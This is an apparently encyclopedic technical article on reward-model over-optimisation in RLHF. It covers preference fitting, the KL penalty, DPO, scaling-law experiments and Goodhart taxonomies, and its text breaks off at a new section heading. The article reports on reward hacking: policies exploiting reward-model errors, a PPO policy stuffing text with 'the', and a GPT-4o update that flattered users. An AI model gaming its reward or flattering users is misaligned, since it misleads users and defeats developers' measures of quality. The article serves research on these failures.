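# Over-optimisation of reward models in preference-based fine-tuning, and the use of evolving prompts to expose and reduce it

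## How a learned preference model stands in for human judgement

Over-optimisation of a reward model is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model on human preferences. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect many of these choices, fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and train the language model to score well with it. The answers improve at first, but if training goes on long enough, the scores may keep rising while the answers get worse, because the reward model only approximates what people want. How soon and how badly this happens depends partly on the prompts, the questions and instructions that developers give both models. Some researchers have proposed writing new prompts during training, either to teach the language model more or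 to expose the reward model's mistakes.

The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application to text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert says the release of ChatGPT made the method famous, and he treats the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, as the canonical version. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe that recipe in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

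### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text taken from the internet. About 40 contractors supplied good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model responds to an instruction instead of continuing its text. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

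The team then collected comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, it sampled four to nine responses, mostly from the policy it had just trained, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so a contractor could provide many comparisons after reading a single prompt.

The team then fitted a reward model to these pairs. It took a copy of the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer (the part that predicts the next word) and trained what remained to output a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Contractors never supplied such numbers. They only chose, so the fit needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which people also use to estimate the strength of players from the results of their games. It gives the probability that a person prefers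 response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points to 95%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average over all pairs of

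−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

A pair adds about 0.05 to the loss if the chosen response leads by three points and about 3.05 if it trails by three, so pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order dominate the fit.

In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. A reward model therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. It still disagreed with the contractor on more than a quarter of the pairs, and an unknown share of those disagreements were errors rather than differences of taste. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that the contractors, who were judging on behalf of users, had not written the prompts and could misread what a user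 wanted.

Researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward and the human judgement it is meant to predict the gold reward. In experiments, a larger reward model often provides the gold reward in place of humans.

### Training the policy on the score

In the last stage, the team used the reward model instead of people to judge responses. It had the policy respond to 31,000 prompts without human labels and scored each response with the reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers can repeat the whole cycle, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and refitting the reward model. OpenAI did a little of this, but most of its comparisons came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

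The policy does not maximise the score alone. Writing π for the policy in training and π_ref for the policy it started from, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over training prompts x and the policy's own responses y. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the new policy gives. It equals zero when the two policies coincide, and a response that training has made a hundred times more probable contributes log 100, or about 4.6. The constant β sets the price of this movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the policy should stay near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it should not collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

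The penalty is a blunt instrument, as the exact solution of the objective makes clear:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The score sits in an exponent. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model rates one response a full point too high. At the optimum that response is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable relative to its rivals than a correct score would have made it. A larger β shrinks the factor, but it shrinks the effect of correct scores in the same way. (Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the figure shows where the pressure leads rather than what a given run will produce.)

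Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model that leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. A developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1 this is just the original policy, and raising n increases the optimisation pressure on the proxy reward. Each answer requires the computation of n responses. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that best-of-n produces a much smaller KL divergence from the original policy than PPO does, which matters when comparing the two methods.

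Other methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the proposal of Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the exact solution and solves it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and the awkward term Z(x) cancels, because it is the same for both responses. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

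−log σ(β log[π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)] − β log[π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)]).

Developers can minimise the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss directly on the stored comparisons, without reinforcement learning or sampling during training. The policy still implicitly fits a reward to the same imperfect data, and Lambert counts DPO and its relatives among the methods prone to over-optimisation.

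### What comparisons leave undetermined

Z(x) cancelled because it depended on the prompt and not on the response. The same goes for any such term. Take a reward model and add to its scores a constant c(x), as large as you like and different for every prompt:

[r(x, y_chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_rejected) + c(x)] = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected).

Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the loss. According to a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so these are differences between responses to the same prompt. If an essay on Rome scores 4 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, the comparisons don't support the conclusion that the essay is better, because adding ten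 points to every answer about tax would fit the data equally well. A trained reward model does output some overall level of reward for each prompt, but that level comes from the network and its training procedure, not from the contractors' choices.

Developers re-centre the scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* normalised scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Both adjustments apply the same correction to all prompts, so they don't remove the separate constants c(x).

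Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a term c(x), which depends on the prompt alone, have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. In practice, the term can still affect training. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, observe that PPO has to learn the level of reward for each prompt, so two reward models with identical preference information can lead it to different policies. Their alternative updates the policy on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, which cancels c(x). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for asking people to compare responses to different prompts, on the grounds that such pairs tend to differ more in quality and so yield better labels. These comparisons would also help set the reward levels of different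 prompts relative to one another, though it is not obvious that people can judge whether a good essay is better than a good tax answer.

The constant c(x) is a serious problem when someone ranks prompts by score, for instance to find those on which the policy does badly, because a low score may come from a low c(x) rather than a poor response.

### The four places where prompts enter

Developers use prompts to train the reward model, train the policy and evaluate the result, and users write their own once the system is deployed. These sets of prompts can differ, as they did in the InstructGPT project.

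The reward model's 33,000 prompts came partly from users of OpenAI's programming interface and partly from contractors, who had made some up to start the process. The policy's 31,000 prompts came only from users. For evaluation, the team held back prompts from customers who were not in the training data. It ran a second test on prompts that people had sent to the older GPT-3 models, and these were seldom phrased as instructions. The user prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying models out, and the team excluded data from customers who had built the models into working products. More than 96% of the dataset was in English, so a product with users in Brazil would receive prompts unlike those in any of the four sets.

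A difference in prompts between stages is a prompt shift, and its effect depends on which stages differ. A shift between reward-model fitting and policy training means the policy trains on scores for prompts unlike any the reward model was fitted on, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not directly constrain those scores. A shift between evaluation and deployment means a fault can go unnoticed until users find it.

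### Preference models among other rewards

RLHF is now one of several methods for training a language model after pretraining. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert divides this training into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, handles style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest kind, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by running tests on a piece of code. Lambert sees most current innovation in this third kind. He also covers language models that act as judges, comparing two answers under written instructions, and rubrics, which are criteria written for a particular prompt and applied by a model. Learned preference models are still used where no program can check the answer. Researchers still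 treat them as standard; the statistical review of April 2026 and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (June 2026) both present the Bradley–Terry fit as a routine part of the pipeline.

Companies' practices are harder to establish, because they publish little about the mix of rewards behind their products. OpenAI disclosed some details after a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they said. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later. According to the company's account, as summarised in Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, OpenAI had added a reward model fitted to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal overpowered the main rewards in training. The new version did well on benchmarks, and users in a trial preferred it. Some expert testers said that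 it felt off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. In a work on British monetary policy, which Lambert cites in its 1984 printing, Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase that Lambert credits to Keith Hoskin in 1996. In RLHF, the regularity is the agreement between score and preference on the responses that people compared, and the pressure comes from PPO or from a large n. The law does not specify how much pressure is too much, so researchers have tracked both rewards in experiments.

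Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, judged by the same measure. An over-optimised policy earns high proxy reward on new prompts too, but that reward is no longer a reliable measure of quality. This distinction holds for the policy but is less clear for the reward model, which can go wrong by generalising badly from its training comparisons to later prompts and responses.

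## Measuring over-optimisation

Atari games have a built-in score, so researchers can easily check a learned reward against the real one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues that made this comparison. The experimenters froze their best fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the return according to the reward model kept rising while the game score plummeted. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and nothing corrected the mistake because nobody was giving further feedback. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend online feedback, in which people keep judging the agent's current behaviour and developers keep updating the reward model.

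Over-optimisation can be defined using the same kind of plot as the Atari one, with average proxy reward and average gold reward plotted against the amount of optimisation, which may be training steps, KL divergence or the n in best-of-n. It is the stretch where the proxy reward still rises and the gold reward falls, so it begins at the peak of the gold curve. A gap between the curves usually opens well before that peak. While both curves are rising, more optimisation still helps, but the gold reward increases by less than the proxy reward.

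Overfitting would instead appear on such a plot as a lower proxy reward on held-out prompts than on training prompts. Over-optimisation can occur without overfitting. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy, so the policy can't overfit to a prompt, but the gold reward of the chosen responses can still fall as n grows.

### A reward model in place of the humans

Unlike games, essays have no built-in score. Human judges could score them, but finding the point where quality peaks takes many measurements, and neighbouring points differ so little that each measurement needs many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

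Their gold reward was the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used a policy to generate pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts and marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also trained two smaller proxies but left them out, as these did little better than chance. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-n, and recorded the gold score along the way. PPO ran without a KL penalty except when they were studying the penalty.

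They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

### The shape of the curves

Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n this divergence can be calculated without running anything. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy score and let u be the fraction that a given response beats. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that response by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses it selects, or log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and for the highest of n draws E[log u] is −1/n. Hence

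KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Sampling 1,000 responses produces a divergence of about 6, and sampling 60,000 only brings it to 10.

Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that the team fitted separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α governs the early rise and β the later fall. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient β in the training objective.)

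Both peaks occur where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height is βd = β·e^(α/β − 1). The gold reward returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak's distance.

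For example, best-of-n might have α = 0.8 and β = 0.16. These values are invented for easy arithmetic.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first hundred samples. The decline after the peak is slow because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, and the gain would vanish only after an impractical 200 billion samples. With these constants, a developer who overshoots the peak wastes a lot of computation but loses only a little quality. PPO does not slow the divergence in this way, since each step starts from the policy that the last step produced and the divergence can keep growing for as long as training runs.

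Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the gold scores in a later experiment up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the full runs when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start. The versions they tried without this defect either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

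They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly in proportion to d with a slight bend. It didn't turn down where the gold reward did, so a developer who watches only the proxy reward can't tell when the gold reward has peaked.

The curves average many prompts, and individual prompts can behave very differently. In one of the team's examples, the gold score rose, fell and rose again as the proxy chose from more responses. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters. Out of 10 responses, the top one by proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris, which had nearly four times the sponge's proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

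### What moves the peak

Larger reward models raised the peak and moved it to a larger d. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as size increased. Because the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), a modest fall in β moves it considerably. For example, if α/β rises from 2 to 2.5, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5.

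More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data helped far less than collecting more. A proxy trained for one pass over 2,000 comparisons had a validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss to 0.684 and left the gold score after optimisation unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models didn't need less data to pass the threshold, and they warn that this may be specific to their setup, since it contradicts other results inside OpenAI.

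Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in this comparison. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The team acknowledges that two policy sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

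The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, allowed the policy in these experiments to reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but it did not improve the gold reward at that divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. If this held generally, developers could drop the penalty and stop training at the right moment instead. However, Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm, which they mostly left at their defaults. The algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves in each update. This indirect limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

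These curves do not establish a single safe KL divergence, because PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. A policy can change in ways that increase divergence without affecting reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead. PPO began with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

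### The predicted gain from retraining

Leike and colleagues' remedy for the Atari failure was to keep collecting feedback. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much this should help. Suppose that developers split training into k rounds. In each one they collect new comparisons on the current policy, train a new reward model and move the policy a distance of d/k. One round then contributes

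(d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)).

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, adding up k such rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Compared with a single round covering the same distance, the gold reward is higher by βd log k.

The derivation requires α and β to stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must score the current policy's responses as accurately as the first scored the initial policy's. It also requires distances to add up across rounds. KL divergence isn't additive in this way, but in the team's runs without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

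The formula can't hold for every k. With k rounds of retraining, the peak would be k times as far out and k times as high, so adding rounds would increase the improvement without limit. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the distance per round gets too small, but they leave open where that happens. It is best taken as a reason to expect early rounds of retraining to help, and researchers have since tried retraining in practice. The formula also leaves out the cost of labels, which rises with every round.

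### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the stored comparisons, so there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) still found a similar decline. The team tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace its logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss. They trained openly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 stood in for the gold reward by judging whether the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts were better than those in the dataset.

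Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Every run made only one pass through the data, so memorising repeated examples is unlikely to explain the decline. The smallest policy drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. The largest held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This differs from Gao and colleagues' result that policy size hardly matters, but in a direct method the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models had done better in the earlier experiments.

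The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula plus a constant, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the dataset. Suppose that a dataset contains two responses to a prompt, that each was preferred to the other once, and that the initial policy gives them equal probability. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, but also when it gives each 0.001 and assigns the remaining 0.998 to a third response that nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny share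 of the possible responses, so many such solutions exist. In a toy model with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the data.

The definition of over-optimisation fits these results only loosely, because there is no separate proxy reward to track. The team instead computed the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities and checked how often it ranked pairs correctly. Among policies of the same size, this accuracy had no discernible relation to the win rate.

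### Tests on newer models

The GPT-3 models in the original experiments are now several generations old. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the closest recent repetition, which used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.3, and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to determine the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe with a formula. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts.

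Their prediction comes from a simple model of selection. Suppose that the gold rewards of the possible responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m responses then lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, and selecting it takes a KL divergence of about log m. With a divergence budget of K, the gain can be at most σ√(2K), which corresponds to the αd term in the earlier formulas. But selecting the best response requires knowing which one it is, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of those are relevant to the prompt, then

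gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

So the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger budget than that buys nothing and risks over-optimisation.

In the experiments, the highest gold reward that each proxy reached rose linearly with √log M, which accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise. This growth is slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. The pattern also held when the team drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which flipped about a third of them. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted as well as √log M, so the exact form is less certain there. The team fitted only the height of the peak, so the results don't test Gao and colleagues' account of how gold reward declines after the peak.

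Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered a thousand. Some of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may therefore come from a wider range of prompts, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

They trained no policies, but Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models were of a newer type that reads two stories and writes down which is better. Some of these judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. The team used judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, in which the judge compares fresh responses from the current policy. A judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold standard,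 and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

Larger judges generally led to better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which agrees with the 2022 results on reward model size. The findings on policy size seem to differ from the 2022 results. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy's gold rating peaked near training step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's near step 320, while the two smallest policies were still near their best when the measurements ended at about step 460. Larger policies may have exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner. But Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured divergence, and a large policy may diverge more with each step, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

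In a separate set of runs, weakening the penalty raised the peak gold rating from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. This could mean that the penalty is harmful, or that the runs stopped before over-optimisation set in, in which case a stronger penalty would only have held back useful progress.

These ratings depend on the gold judge, which may not match human preferences. The team trained it on Reddit votes, and it agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. Of the stories they examined from one policy at its highest gold rating, 94% began with the same line. People would presumably have tired of that line, so human approval may well have peaked before the gold rating did. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their own work is that a synthetic gold reward can be used to find where the proxy departs from the gold model, but not where the gold model departs from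 what people want.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a much smaller example from legal reasoning. Across three early checkpoints of one training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at the last checkpoint was about 0.007, hundreds of times smaller than the values in the best-of-n experiments. If the software averaged the divergence over tokens, as is common, the figure for a whole response would be much larger, so the numbers may not be comparable. Even so, a low reported KL divergence did not rule out a fall in accuracy.

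### Prompts from a single source

Gao and colleagues drew all their prompts from the InstructGPT distribution, both for training the proxies and for optimising against them, so the proxies never scored an unfamiliar kind of prompt. As optimisation proceeded, however, the policy gave more and more answers of a kind rare in the comparison data, which is a response shift. The formulas describe how gold reward changes under that shift alone, and α and β might take quite different values for a reward model that also scores new kinds of prompt.

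Most of the newer tests also draw their prompts from the training distribution. Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies on unseen prompts, but took them from the same collection as the training prompts, and coding made up about a third of both sets. Raychev and colleagues used only creative-writing prompts in their experiments with trained judges. *APLOT* (2025) is an exception, with 300 test prompts from outside the training distribution. Its proxies had 8 billion parameters and its gold model 27 billion. When several established reward models selected among responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, the gold scores levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, which is only about 19 samples by the best-of-n formula. With the paper's own reward model, they kept improving over the whole range. Best-of-n also changes the responses, so the early plateau or decline can't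 be attributed to the prompts alone.

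## Four ways the score and the judgement come apart

The fitted curves describe how the gold reward rises and falls during optimisation, but not why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can stop it from tracking the goal, and Gao and colleagues use these categories to interpret their curves. The cause matters when using new prompts to find a reward model's mistakes, because they expose some kinds of mistake much more readily than others.

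Manheim and Garrabrant start with a simple kind of optimisation, in which a regulator wants a high value of some goal but can measure only a proxy, and so accepts every state of the world where the proxy exceeds a threshold. In RLHF, the regulator is the developer, the states are responses, the goal is the gold reward, and the proxy is the proxy reward. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures. Causal failures arise when the regulator changes the world instead of selecting from it, and adversarial failures require another agent with different goals.

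### Noise in the score

In a regressional failure, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise. For example, a reward model fitted to a few thousand comparisons will also fit chance patterns in that sample, and will score some responses too high for reasons unrelated to their quality. The top-scoring response to a prompt is then probably good, but also probably overrated.

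Gao and colleagues calculate by how much. Let X be the gold reward of a response and Z the error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and both follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Suppose that both averages are zero, the gold reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5. The last factor is 1/1.5, or two thirds, so a response with a proxy score of +3 has an expected gold reward of +2. The remaining point is luck. (The formula also holds approximately for errors that are not normal, provided they are small.)

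The factor is positive whenever the gold reward varies, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. With these variances, when the highest-scoring of 100 responses is chosen, its proxy score averages 3.07 and its gold reward averages 2.05. With 10,000 responses, the averages are 4.72 and 3.14. The gap grows from about 1 to about 1.6, but the gold reward keeps rising. Noisier scores would slow this rise but not reverse it, because the factor would stay positive. With an error variance of 9, it would be 0.1.

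*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique, argues that regressional failure is not an instance of Goodhart's law. Its reasons are that the proxy was imperfect before anyone selected on it, and that an extra point of proxy score predicts as large a gain in quality at the top of the range as in the middle. If over-optimisation means a fall in the gold reward, the critique is right that this kind of noise doesn't cause it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional failure as the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. But multiplying every score by two thirds corrects the forecast without changing which response ranks first.

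New prompts reveal little about noise that is independent from one prompt to the next, and correcting such an error on one prompt barely improves the reward model's scores on others. Training on many prompts can still help, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them and the errors tend to average out. Best-of-n selects a response separately for each prompt, so adding prompts does not change its shortfall.

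### Errors with heavy tails

Gao and colleagues did see the gold reward fall. They conclude that either the noise violates their assumptions or another kind of failure is involved. The assumptions matter because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, which are more often large. The probability that such an error exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(ax) · P(error > x) grows without limit for every a > 0.

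If the error has a heavy tail and the gold reward has a sufficiently lighter one, a very high proxy score almost certainly comes from a very large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the proxy threshold for accepting responses rises, the average gold reward of the accepted responses returns to that of unselected ones, even if the error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and the gold reward has no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

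They also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. In most cases, the standard deviation of the gold reward was twice that of the error. With normal errors, the gold reward rose throughout. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it began to fall between n = 100 and n = 1,000 in five of six combinations, and at a much larger n in the sixth. Independent noise can therefore produce a peak in the gold reward, though in this model the reward only falls back towards its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines which form holds.

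The KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. Suppose that training raises the total probability of responses scoring above some high value t to c/t. Together they add at least c to the average proxy reward, at a cost in KL divergence of roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(score > t)].

If c = 1 and the score has a heavy tail with P(score > t) = 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the policy gives a response scoring above t once in a thousand times, and its divergence from the original policy is about 0.013. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.00003, and the gain in average proxy reward is at least as large. With the lighter tail P(score > t) = e^(−t), the divergence stays close to 1 at both values of t. So under a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the gold reward itself has a light tail, a policy that has moved so little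 can't be much better than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Raising the penalty coefficient β does not remove the problem, because Z(x), the term that makes the probabilities in the exact solution add up to one, is infinite for every β.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow, in which case the gold reward might improve too. They see more danger in holding the divergence at a fixed target. They demonstrated this with PPO, using a reward model as the gold reward and adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to form the proxy. Even with a divergence target of 0.5, the policy ended up filling its text with "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. Limiting the size of the rewards would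 have prevented this.

A reward model that scores responses of limited length can't have strictly heavy-tailed errors, because there are only finitely many responses, but its scores could follow a heavy-tailed pattern over a wide range. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for random strings of tokens looked roughly normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger one. For text written by Llama 2, the larger model's scores also looked roughly normal. The team then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. A policy that gave the best one 1% of the time would have needed a KL divergence of 13.35 to raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Such a small gain for that much divergence makes catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for these two models. But a search can't cover every sequence,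 and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors.

Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments to dependence between error and quality, although they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails. Dependence can cause such a fall even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with variance 1. Responses within one point of the average receive scores with normal errors of variance 4, and all other scores are exact. A score of 6 could then come from an excellent response or from a mediocre one with a large error, and the second is far more likely. Raising the minimum score for acceptance from 1 to 3 lowers the average gold reward of the accepted responses from 0.74 to 0.34.

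### Responses outside the range of the comparisons

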